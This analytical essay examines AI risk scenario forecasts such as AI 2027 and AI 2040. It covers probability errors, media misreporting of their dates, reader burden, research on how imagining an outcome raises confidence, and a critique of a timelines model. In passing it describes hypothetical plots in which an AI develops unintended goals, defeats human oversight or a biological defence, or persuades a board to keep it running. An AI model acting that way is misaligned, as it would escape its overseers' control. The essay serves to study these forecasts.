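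Someone who wants a disaster to look likely can misuse arithmetic just as critics can. If they list ten independent routes to the disaster and give each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the right figure was 2% each, the total should have been about 18%. An author can therefore reach an alarming total by inflating each probability by a few percentage points, without making any single claim that looks extreme.

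### Which details carry the conclusion

Both mistakes can arise from one short story, as in this invented example. AI systems automate coding, a foreign government steals the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI), and the developers lose oversight of their AI. The author gives automated coding a probability of 0.5 and, if that happens, gives theft a probability of 0.4. Once coding is automated, loss of oversight has a probability of 0.30 if there is a theft, perhaps because a frightened company cuts corners, and 0.25 if there isn't. Without automated coding, the developers never lose oversight.

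The full story has a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.06$$

But the developers can also lose oversight when nobody steals anything:

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.075$$

So the total probability of losing oversight is 0.135, and the full story accounts for less than half of it. A reader who makes the Linda mistake will think the full story is more likely than loss of oversight in general. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives only 0.06, so a critic who treats that as the risk of losing oversight will leave out the other 0.075.

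If perfect security made theft impossible and changed nothing else, the risk of losing oversight would be $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, which is barely lower. If automated coding never arrived, the risk would drop to zero. The risk therefore depends much more on automated coding than on theft. Yet a theft by foreign spies makes a much better scene, and people would probably spend more time arguing about it.

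People with different estimates may disagree about which details the conclusion depends on. Someone who thinks oversight would fail only 5% of the time without a theft gets a total probability of 0.075, which perfect security would cut to 0.025. On that estimate, the theft accounts for most of the conclusion's probability, and security deserves far more attention. A detail's importance also depends on the conclusion in question. If the story's main point were that a rival country will catch up, the theft might be its most important event.

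### The year in the title

Many readers have treated the date in *AI 2027* as essential to the scenario, while the authors treated it as adjustable. The year was originally Kokotajlo's median. A co-author explained on a forum that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, when the draft was nearly final and changing all the dates would have been a lot of work. The others, whose estimates were often later (Lifland's median was reportedly 2031), found 2027 plausible and close enough to the most likely year. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

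The year a forecaster considers most likely for AGI's arrival (their mode) can differ from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, but spreads the remaining probability thinly over decades. Their mode is 2027, but their median could easily be 2031. If a journalist compares the 2027 in an old title with the 2031 in a new interview, the forecaster will seem to have pushed their forecast back four years, even though they haven't changed their mind.

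Several newspapers made roughly this mistake around the beginning of 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group's response, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), explains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the mode of the old forecast with a prediction that used median settings in the new model. The newspapers also implied that this prediction represented Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

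The group accepted part of the blame for the first error because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The confusion about who made the prediction is more discouraging, because the forecasting website stated near the top that the default dates were Lifland's. The group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Its forecasts have kept changing, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes slightly shorter timelines. A story about experts steadily pushing back the date would therefore mislead readers even if every number in it were right.

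Some people who share the authors' fears have criticized the title "AI 2027". One wrote that it was meant to look prophetic and would sacrifice the team's credibility once 2027 came. A team member answered that they had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" themselves, and that the team would probably have changed the title if this critic had objected before the launch. Another reply was that if AI has advanced dramatically by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the group, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

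That reply probably works for people who read the scenario and care about its general picture, but less well for those who know only the title. They may think a missed date refutes the whole scenario, and the title is too short to include the median estimates that would show otherwise.

### Forecast or recommendation?

*AI 2040* raises a different problem. It is presented as a recommendation but is also meant to be realistic, so any given event might be there because it is recommended or because it is realistic. A consultant who had spent part of the previous year criticising drafts for the AI Futures Project made this objection in July 2026. The group paid for the criticism and asked the consultant to publish it alongside the launch, but did not review the text.

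The consultant calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. This format can show a way for many good developments to fit together, but readers cannot tell which parts the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and humanity hands over control in 2040. This could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they think they can persuade people to support. The consultant would prefer a far slower handover and thinks the authors might agree, but the text doesn't make their view clear.

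The pace of progress raises the same question. Even with its slowdown, the scenario includes "five centuries in five years" of progress. The consultant doubts that anyone wants this, even people who favour faster AI development. If the authors chose that pace because they thought nothing slower was politically feasible, they may have made slower options look even less feasible. Opponents could now say that even safety advocates want rapid progress.

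A plain forecast includes events because the author thinks they're likely, and a plain wish list includes them because the author wants them, so neither has this ambiguity. When an author selects for both likelihood and desirability, an event's absence is also ambiguous. *AI 2040* might leave out a more democratic handover because its authors consider it unrealistic or because they don't want it.

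One reader suggested that the supplements already address these questions, since an appendix discusses how plausible and desirable various policies are, and a collapsed section covers the 2040 handover. If so, putting the answers there still left the text unclear even to a consultant who had worked on the project.

The consultant proposed deleting every date after the US–China deal, because the pace from then on should depend on things nobody can foresee, such as how quickly alignment research advances and what citizens vote for. This seems a good suggestion for *AI 2040*, at least for the main text. Dates are important in a scenario forecast because they let people check the author's record. The later dates in *AI 2040* are of little use for this, because they apply only if governments adopt a plan that the authors think is unlikely to be adopted. Keeping them also invites the summary "hand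 over control to AI by 2040," which is easy to repeat. But without any timetable, readers couldn't see how long the authors expect the pause to last, which is one of the first things a government would ask. Giving durations as ranges in a supplement would preserve most of that information.

### When a critic refutes one detail

People disagree about how much of a scenario an error discredits. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) starts from the legal maxim "false in one thing, false in everything". Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of economic growth, finds the economics of *AI 2040* weak even if one accepts its technology. That makes him wonder about the rest of its imagined world and the policies based on it.

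Pethokoukis himself says the maxim lets a jury disregard a witness who lies about a *material* fact. A detail is material in this sense if the scenario's conclusions depend on it, which is usually not true of an invented election result. An honest mistake about a minor detail is also not a lie. It is some evidence of carelessness, so readers can reasonably trust the scenario's other claims a little less, but that evidence is weak if the writers had careful reasons for those claims.

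When criticized, authors often make the opposite argument, that their story was only one example of a wider class of outcomes. If Buterin is right that better air filtering and fast tests would stop the biological attack in *AI 2027*, for example, the race ending fails as written, but a hostile AI might have some other way to win. The arithmetic supports this argument up to a point. In the invented example above, proving that theft is impossible lowers the probability of the full story from 0.06 to zero but lowers the risk of losing oversight by only 0.01. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people tend to judge an outcome less likely when it can happen in many individually unlikely ways than when it follows from one smooth sequence, even if the two are equally probable.

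However, an author who answers each objection with "there are other routes" can protect a claim from any test, because they never have to specify those routes or say how likely they are. Ruling out a route must reduce the total probability, unless an equally dangerous route takes its place. An author who never lowers their estimate after losing an argument about a route is implying that none of the routes mattered, which makes it unclear what the estimate is based on.

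An author can avoid this by naming, before anyone criticises the story, the steps that every route needs. Someone who believed the numbers in the example could say that the whole conclusion depends on automated coding. Critics would then know which step to challenge, and the author couldn't later treat automated coding as an incidental detail. Critics can also choose to challenge the common steps, as Buterin partly did when he argued that defences would improve along with weapons.

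### How well the remedies work

The AI Futures Project's main remedy is to put the uncertainty in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, which works for readers who look at them. Marcus found a thoughtful appendix behind *AI 2027* and used it against the main text. It shows that all of the forecasters consulted allowed for superhuman coding to arrive after 2027, possibly after 2050, and by his reading only one gave it even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He complains that none of this comes through in the story. The project deserves credit for publishing a supplement that let a hostile reader check its confidence. But people who read only the narrative won't see these caveats, and the newspapers' mistake about Lifland's dates suggests that even a visible label can fail to prevent a misreading.

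Where qualifications appear probably matters more than how many there are. A sentence in the main text at the point where the evidence runs out, or a short list, at the top, of the steps the conclusion depends on, would reach many people who never open an expandable box. Neither would interrupt the story much. The list would also show critics which objections the writers consider serious.

Probabilities inside the text would be more exact but would spoil the story if they appeared in every paragraph. They also need careful wording, because a reader who sees "theft: 40%" may not realise that the figure assumes automated coding. Counts may work better than percentages, because they led to fewer errors in the experiments. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages in a version of the heart-attack problem, 65% broke the conjunction rule. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men,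 25% did. When the students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 before combining the two, the rate fell to 11%.

A scenario writer could copy this in a single box. For the example above, it would show that of 1,000 imagined futures, AI automates coding in 500, a theft follows in 200 of those, and the full story happens in 60. It would also show that the developers lose oversight in 135 futures, with or without a theft. Comparing 60 with 135 is useful because it lets readers see the bare outcome beside the detailed one, which the Istanbul forecasters never did. Counts may help less without that comparison. In the 2021 replication, people who judged only one description of Linda still made the error with frequencies. These experiments used short questions about strangers, so we can only guess how well the format would work for someone absorbed in a long story about AI.

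Writing several stories with the same ending is the most direct way to show which details the conclusion doesn't need. If oversight fails in a story with a theft, in another where security holds, and in a third without any foreign rival, readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the theft. *AI 2027* instead has two endings that branch from the same committee vote. They show how much depends on that decision, but they share every earlier event, including the theft of Agent-2, so they cannot show whether the conclusion would hold without the theft.

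Writing more stories also takes more work and may create a new bias, because people tend to give the parts of a possibility a higher total probability than they would give the whole. An author could guard against this by first writing down the total probability of the ending, then dividing it among the stories and a category for routes nobody has thought of.

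## Information density: what a long scenario costs its readers

Footnotes, supplements and alternative stories can make a scenario more careful, but they also give people more to read. A policymaker can take in "the United States and China should slow down AI together" in seconds. Someone who gets the same idea from the story in *AI 2040* has to read as far as 2029, when the two governments make their deal. The AI Futures Project calls this problem low information density.

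Most obviously, a long scenario takes a lot of time to read. Readers may also finish it without knowing which claims its authors cared about most. Because of the length, many people will rely on someone else's summary, which may leave out the caveats.

### Three hours of reading

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The full PDF of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* contains about 250,000 characters, or roughly 42,000 words at six characters a word. The true word count is somewhat lower because the character count includes the web addresses of links.

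The PDF of *AI 2040* is 90 pages long, according to SmarterX, a company with an AI podcast, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*. At 400 to 500 words a page, it would be about as long as *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered the same plan in about 400 words.

| Text | Approximate words | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Axios story about *AI 2040* | 400 | 2 minutes |
| *AI 2027* up to October 2027, without notes or endings | 15,000 | 1 hour |
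| *AI 2027*, full PDF | 42,000 | 3 hours |
| *AI 2040*, PDF | 36,000–45,000 | 2½ to 3 hours |

These times are probably too short for anyone who stops to think about the technical passages. They also exclude most of the supporting material. The menu on the AI Futures Project's site for *AI 2040* links to 15 supplements on subjects from verification to the government of outer space.

In the three hours it takes to read the scenario, someone who works on AI policy could instead read seven 6,000-word papers by people who disagree with one another. Three hours isn't much for someone who does this work full time, but the scenario still has to be worth more to them than those papers.

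Many long policy documents have few readers. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) found that nearly a third of the policy reports it examined had never been downloaded. Download counts are a crude measure, since they include downloads by people outside government and don't show whether anyone opened the file. *AI 2027* reached far more readers than most such reports.

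A long scenario may also influence officials who never read it. One forum user wondered who *AI 2040* was for, since much of it would seem strange to an ordinary politician. Another guessed that politicians' staff read these documents, and thought that writing them raises the authors' standing, so politicians are more likely to ask for their advice. If that is right, the length matters less to the politician, whose impression of the scenario depends largely on what the staff member passes on.

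### Finding the main claims

*AI 2027* has no recommendation, whereas a memo usually opens with one. Its plot includes a theft by Chinese spies, a misaligned AI and a struggle over who controls the technology, and readers have to decide for themselves which matters most.

Vice President Vance may have taken the arms race as the main point of AI 2027. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which he was unsure about pausing AI, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The critic concludes that if the scenario was meant to make officials like Vance take a pause seriously, it failed completely. The critic thinks only someone already very invested in AI safety would see safety as the most important part of the story.

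That seems too strong. Vance was describing the same dilemma the committee in *AI 2027* faces over Agent-4. He may have understood the story and drawn a different lesson from it, or he may have held this view before he read it. But the episode shows that a reader can accept much of the plot and still reject what safety advocates would conclude from it.

*AI 2040* states its recommendation openly, yet two journalists covering it emphasised different things. Axios described a slowdown lasting perhaps a decade, with more transparency and power spread across more companies and countries. Semafor's *View*, which warns that the document "is not light reading", described a plan that pauses development for a couple of years and still produces enormous economic growth. Both descriptions have a basis in the plan, but a politician would probably react differently to a two-year pause than to a ten-year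 delay.

A scenario can also be long without giving much space to the part a reader doubts. Kaveh (2026) complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science, then kill off humanity in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, already accepted that superintelligence was possible. He wanted to know how it would move so much material around the world, or prepare a global attack without anyone noticing. A reader like him spends most of the three hours on claims he doesn't dispute.

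### What summaries lose

In January 2026, the business magazine Inc published *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*. The article opens by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. It adds that he and his co-authors had announced that unchecked AI development would produce superintelligence by then and destroy humanity as a result.

Almost every part of Inc's account of *AI 2027* is wrong. In the scenario, an AI that can outperform the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives that December. Humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030, more than three years after the date Inc gave. The AI Futures Project also describes the story as one of many possible futures.

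The error then spread to Spanish. *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, a version of the article on the Argentine site Ekko Noticias, repeats the April 2027 date. It ends by saying that the arrival of superintelligence is much murkier than *AI 2027* suggested, but *AI 2027* itself warned that the pace of events was very uncertain.

Other coverage was more careful but still made mistakes. The Guardian had reported on Kokotajlo's revised forecasts earlier that month. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's story, kept two important caveats: 2027 was a "most likely" estimate, and extinction happened in only one possible ending. But it put the extinction in the mid-2030s, as did TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site. The scenario's date is mid-2030, which differs by only one letter in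 English but is about five years earlier.

The length of *AI 2027* doesn't fully explain these mistakes. In November 2025, two months before Inc's article, its authors added a note to the introduction about how uncertain the date was. A journalist could have found it in a minute or two. The AI Futures Project later listed Inc, the Guardian and the Daily Mirror among the outlets that had wrongly implied it was confident about 2027. Some of the coverage also confused modes with medians, which is a separate error.

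Inc could have kept the caveats by adding only eight words to its 13-word opening sentence. An accurate version might be: "In one of two endings to a scenario whose authors stress that its dates are uncertain, AI kills humanity in 2030." That sentence is less exciting, which may be why Inc left the caveats out. The scenario's length probably does more harm after the article is published, because someone who reads a striking claim about a document that takes three hours to read is unlikely to check it.

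Writers' summaries of their own scenarios can also sound more certain than the originals. The introduction to *AI 2040* describes *AI 2027* as a prediction that the race between AI companies would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". The sentence has a footnote, but anyone who quotes it will probably omit the footnote. Writers who shorten their own scenario this way can't expect a newspaper to be more careful.

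### What research on readers suggests

Good evidence supports the AI Futures Project's reply that stories are easier to understand. In *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, Mar, Li and colleagues (2021) combined experiments with more than 33,000 participants in total and found that people understood and remembered stories better than essays, by about 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average story reader would score higher than about 71% of essay readers.

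Interesting but irrelevant details can reduce learning. Education researchers call them "seductive details". For example, a lesson on how lightning forms might include an anecdote about a golfer struck by lightning, which students enjoy but doesn't explain the process. *Keep It Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined 58 studies and found that such details reduced learning by about 0.33 standard deviations. The average student who saw them would do better than only about 37% of those who didn't.

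These findings are compatible because a story can help readers follow a chain of causes, while colourful details outside that chain distract them. In *AI 2027*, the way each AI system helps build the next is part of the argument, so telling it as a story probably helps. The exact 6–4 vote of the committee is closer to a seductive detail. *AI 2027* jokes in its introduction that the fun parts of the story are Scott Alexander's and the boring parts are the other authors'. It would be useful to know which parts readers remember a month later.

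Readers can also remember a story without remembering how confident its authors were. A reader could recall the biological weapons perfectly and forget that the other ending exists. A memory test for a scenario forecast would therefore need to cover the uncertainty as well as the plot.

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to stories. Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of narrative and statistical evidence using meta-analysis*, found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories, with a correlation of about 0.10. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence*, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found that stories were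 more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat.

Human extinction is about as severe as threats get, so a story may be the more persuasive format for this subject. But a story could persuade readers even if its claims were wrong, so being more persuasive wouldn't necessarily help them judge the risk better. All five reviews came out before *AI 2027*, so none covers how people read it. Most of the experiments they reviewed used far shorter texts, and someone who enjoys a one-page story may give up on a 90-page one.

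Stories about AI can reach a large audience. In February 2026, an investment research firm published a scenario about AI and the economy that drew millions of views and reportedly pushed down the shares of some large companies, though critics attacked its economic logic. People who have tried to explain AI risk report that most newcomers ask for a concrete account of what would happen. One such person argued that *AI 2027* is valuable mainly as communication, and that its details make the picture concrete but needn't be correct. That is a reasonable defence of the format, but readers would need to know to treat the details that way.

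### Shorter versions

For *AI 2027*, the short list of main ideas that the AI Futures Project recommends might look like this:

- AI could automate AI research within a few years, although nobody knows the year.
- Automated research would probably make AI progress much faster, but it is hard to predict how much faster.
- Training may give an AI goals its developers didn't intend, and they may be unable to prove that this has happened.
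- In a close race, the developers would be tempted to keep using the AI anyway.

This takes under 20 seconds to read. It contains no doomsday date, so a journalist working from it would have had trouble reporting one such as "April 2027". It also states the uncertainty in the same sentences as the claims, which makes the uncertainty harder to cut.

The weakness of a list is that it gives conclusions without the reasons for them. When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, it warned that summaries don't do the scenario justice, since the purpose was to work things out step by step. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, is a useful compromise because it restates the claims with some of the arguments. For example, some people object that AI researchers would soon run short of computing power for their experiments. Alexander responds that the AI 2027 team had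 asked human researchers how much faster they could work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power. A sceptic can go straight to that argument without reading the story first.

*AI 2040* is layered for readers with different amounts of time. The site opens with a short description of the plan and links to a summary, a list of common questions and a page on how the plan addresses five main problems. The full story and supplements follow. The Centre for Future Generations puts its key takeaways before its five scenarios. These takeaways focus on where policy needs to become more resilient, which is probably what an official most wants to know.

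Layers work only if the top one is sound on its own, since many people will read no further. The opening description of *AI 2040* does this well, because it includes the startling fact that the countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computing power. The Axios story doesn't mention this. A senator who learned about the plan only from Axios could endorse it as a call for caution and transparency, then be shocked to discover what else it involved.

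Video can reach people who would never open a 90-page PDF. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes material about AI risk, made a summary of *AI 2027* called *We're not ready for superintelligence*. It lasts about 35 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time it takes to read the full PDF, and has had millions of views. But a view count includes people who leave early, and it's harder to skim for the main claims or check a footnote in a video than in a text.

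Kokotajlo seems to expect other people to do much of this retelling. He told Semafor that his group's goal with *AI 2040* was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something more compelling. Authors who take that approach could at least test their summary on a dozen people who know nothing about the project before releasing it. They could ask these readers what the authors expect to happen, by when, and how confident those authors are. If several readers answer "the end of the world in 2027", the summary needs revising.

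## Illusory confidence: when explaining a future makes it seem likelier

A reader may spend three hours with *AI 2027*, but its authors spent more than half a year on it, so they had far more time to be persuaded by their own story.

Suppose a writer wants to describe how developers could lose control of an AI. They imagine one route, such as a company deploying a system too early because a rival is close behind. They soon find causes for it, since companies do rush to beat rivals. The route now makes sense, so they stop looking for others. When someone later asks how likely a loss of control is, the story comes to mind immediately, and the writer takes this ease as evidence that it could well happen.

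That last step is the simulation heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1982. They distinguished it from the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so people who judge its likelihood by how easily one comes to mind have to imagine one.

Leaving parts of a story unexplained does little to weaken this effect. The sentence "the AI persuades the board to keep it running" takes seconds to write and is easy to picture, even if the writer has no idea what the AI would say.

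### What happens when people imagine an outcome

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Both groups had the same news available, so the difference is hard to explain by what they knew about the candidates.

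Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's win–loss record were no different. In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and this made no further difference.

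*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many similar results. In an early experiment by Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event they explained was hypothetical, but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

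Imagining something can also affect what people do. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined having cable later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about its advantages.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem less likely if the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues showed this in 1985 by describing an invented disease to students. Students who imagined having the disease thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. AI scenario writers may therefore underrate dangers that are hard to picture. A slow change in an AI's goals over thousands of training steps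 is much harder to picture than a spy copying files.

In a review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler concludes that explaining or imagining an outcome makes people more confident in it because they temporarily assume it is true. They then check how well the outcome accounts for the evidence, and pay less attention to alternatives that might account for the evidence equally well. On this view, any task that involves treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it.

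Kokotajlo's method of writing scenarios year by year probably makes the story more coherent, but it also means that the writer of a ten-year scenario spends most of the project assuming that the early years went as described. Such an assumption can make events seem likelier even to people who don't believe it, as Ross's participants show.

### Learning or bias?

Someone who becomes more confident in an outcome after writing a scenario about it may be right to do so. If they found a route to the outcome that they had overlooked, they should raise their estimate.

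Hirt and Markman's first experiment helps separate learning from bias, because the evidence favoured neither side. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, each of whom had made two risky and two cautious choices on a test. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. The first group estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success at 0.65, the second at −0.17, and students who had explained nothing at 0.32. Explaining moved the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, so they can't both have been learning the truth from the same evidence.

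Students who had explained one relationship seem to have stopped looking for alternatives. In their written reasons for their answers, they mentioned an average of 1.29 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 for students who had explained nothing. They were also no less confident in their answers than the other students, so they had no sense that anything was wrong.

Gathering more material may not protect a writer from overconfidence either. In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a case study of a troubled young man in four parts. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Much of what a scenario writer adds is invented, unlike Oskamp's case material, so it gives them even less reason to become more confident.

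Most of these experiments are old and had students write for minutes about matters in which they had little stake. Still, Tešić and Hahn, in a much later paper, describe research as consistently showing that explaining an event raises confidence in it. It is harder to say how large the effect would be for professional forecasters who work on one story for months. They know more, which seemed to protect people somewhat in Hirt and Markman's experiments, but they also have far longer to become attached to the story.

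### When explaining reveals ignorance

Research on the illusion of explanatory depth seems to point the other way. People often think they understand how something works until they try to explain it.

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots.

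The result for film plots is relevant because scenarios have both a plot and mechanisms. Someone who can retell *AI 2027* from memory probably does know the plot as well as they think. But they could easily mistake this for knowing how Agent-4 would speed up research, and people overestimate their knowledge of how things work the most.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing how to use a device and knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a phone connects to a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a scenario can describe what an AI system does for its company without explaining how the system does it.

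Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied this idea to politics. They asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and carbon permit trading, then had each person explain how two of the policies worked. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. People who gave their political positions both before and after explaining also became slightly more moderate.

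In a second experiment, some people explained how a policy worked while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons lowered people's ratings of their own understanding less than explaining did, and it did not make their positions more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues used this difference to reconcile their results with Hirt and Markman's. A person can give a value or something they have heard as a reason for supporting a policy without knowing how the policy works, but they may discover that they can't describe the mechanism when they try.

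The effect on political positions hasn't held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio repeated the second experiment with 306 and then 405 people, and ran versions of a third with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions were just as extreme as before. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists another failure, by Walker and colleagues in 2023, in its entry for the original study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. People in that replication took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

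Crawford and Ruscio did replicate an older finding that justifying a belief makes people more committed to it. So the better-supported conclusion is that explaining a mechanism makes people more aware of their ignorance but may not change their opinions.

### Do scenarios reduce confusion?

These experiments help test the AI Futures Project's claim that scenario scrutiny reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. Listing reasons for a policy is a bit like making an abstract argument for it, and explaining how it works is a bit like writing a scenario. By that analogy, Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment gives the claim some support, because the people who explained mechanisms noticed more of what they didn't understand. But its final analysis included only 112 participants, who wrote about taxes and healthcare rather than future technology.

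The group noticed that its own plan was missing verification technology, which fits this pattern. Asking how something works is useful because the writer may be unable to answer.

Scenarios also contain many explanations of why people act as they do, and these are usually easy to come up with. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. If the vote had gone the other way, a writer could have said that the whistleblower's memo frightened the members. Ross's participants had to explain very different futures for a psychiatric patient, and the futures they explained came to seem more likely to them. Finding a good reason for an event is therefore weak evidence that it will happen if the writer could have found an equally good reason for the opposite.

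Writing a scenario can also reveal a gap in the writer's understanding without filling it. The people in Rozenblit and Keil's study could read an expert's account of how a zipper works after trying to write their own, but no expert can tell a scenario writer how a superintelligence would run an economy. The writer can admit this in the text, or can invent something and move on, as Kokotajlo did at several points in *What 2026 looks like*. Inventing something removes the gap from the story but leaves the writer as confused as before.

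Even a writer who admits the gap may remain just as sure of the outcome, as Crawford and Ruscio's participants did. Sometimes that is reasonable, since an amateur can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to say how. People who worry about superintelligence often make this comparison. But in such cases the confidence comes from an abstract argument about ability, which the detailed story does not strengthen.

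The AI Futures Project's claim is therefore plausible when the confusion is about how a plan would work. The experiments give little reason to think that writing a scenario improves a writer's estimate of the outcome's probability, and some reason to think it could make the estimate worse. Writers can check for this by recording a probability before they start and another after they finish. If the second is higher, they should be able to name what they learned that justifies the increase.

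### Readers and the models behind *AI 2027*

Readers of a scenario also have to imagine its outcome, and many will have thought about the subject much less than the writers have. A single event can shift people's estimates by a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a public event at Harvard, where the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI. People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. This evidence is only loosely related, because a talk differs from a written scenario and the audience may simply have heard good arguments.

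*AI 2027* came with research supplements, graphs and simulation code, which gave readers another reason for confidence. In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of one supplement, the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The critic suspected that the scenario spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with seemingly rigorous research, but thought the research was much weaker than it looked.

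The forecast relied on data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters started with 15-minute tasks, which AI could complete 80% of the time, and projected how fast this length would grow. They gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

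The critic's main technical objection was to this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months, the third takes about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

So the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whatever the starting task length. Someone who changed that starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The critic accepted that such a curve could be a useful short-term approximation, but thought the authors had given little reason to choose it. They had also treated the 10% figure as certain, even though it strongly affected the result.

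A second objection concerned the authors' preferred method, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. One forecaster's most likely date fell outside the range the curve gave. Lifland said the curve had informed their choices. The critic at first called the supplement's account a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in one of the supplement's tables, but still thought the presentation was misleading.

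The third objection, the most relevant to readers, is that *AI 2027* included a curve that neither of its forecasting methods had produced. The steeply rising curve appeared on a graph of METR's data, in a note explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander nonetheless shared a version of the graph as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo cited a new AI model's result as consistent with it, though he said it was too early to tell. Lifland told the critic that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. After comparing it with simulation runs, he agreed that it didn't represent them well.

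To show how little could be concluded from the data, the critic drew six curves that arguably fitted it. A superhuman coder arrived within about a year on some curves, took up to ten years on others, and never arrived on one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the critic had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They blamed the communication problems on a lack of polish, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said that the criticism wouldn't move their median much, but later edited their reply to concede that it plausibly could. They called their forecast "(unfortunately)" the best in the world, and challenged others to do better.

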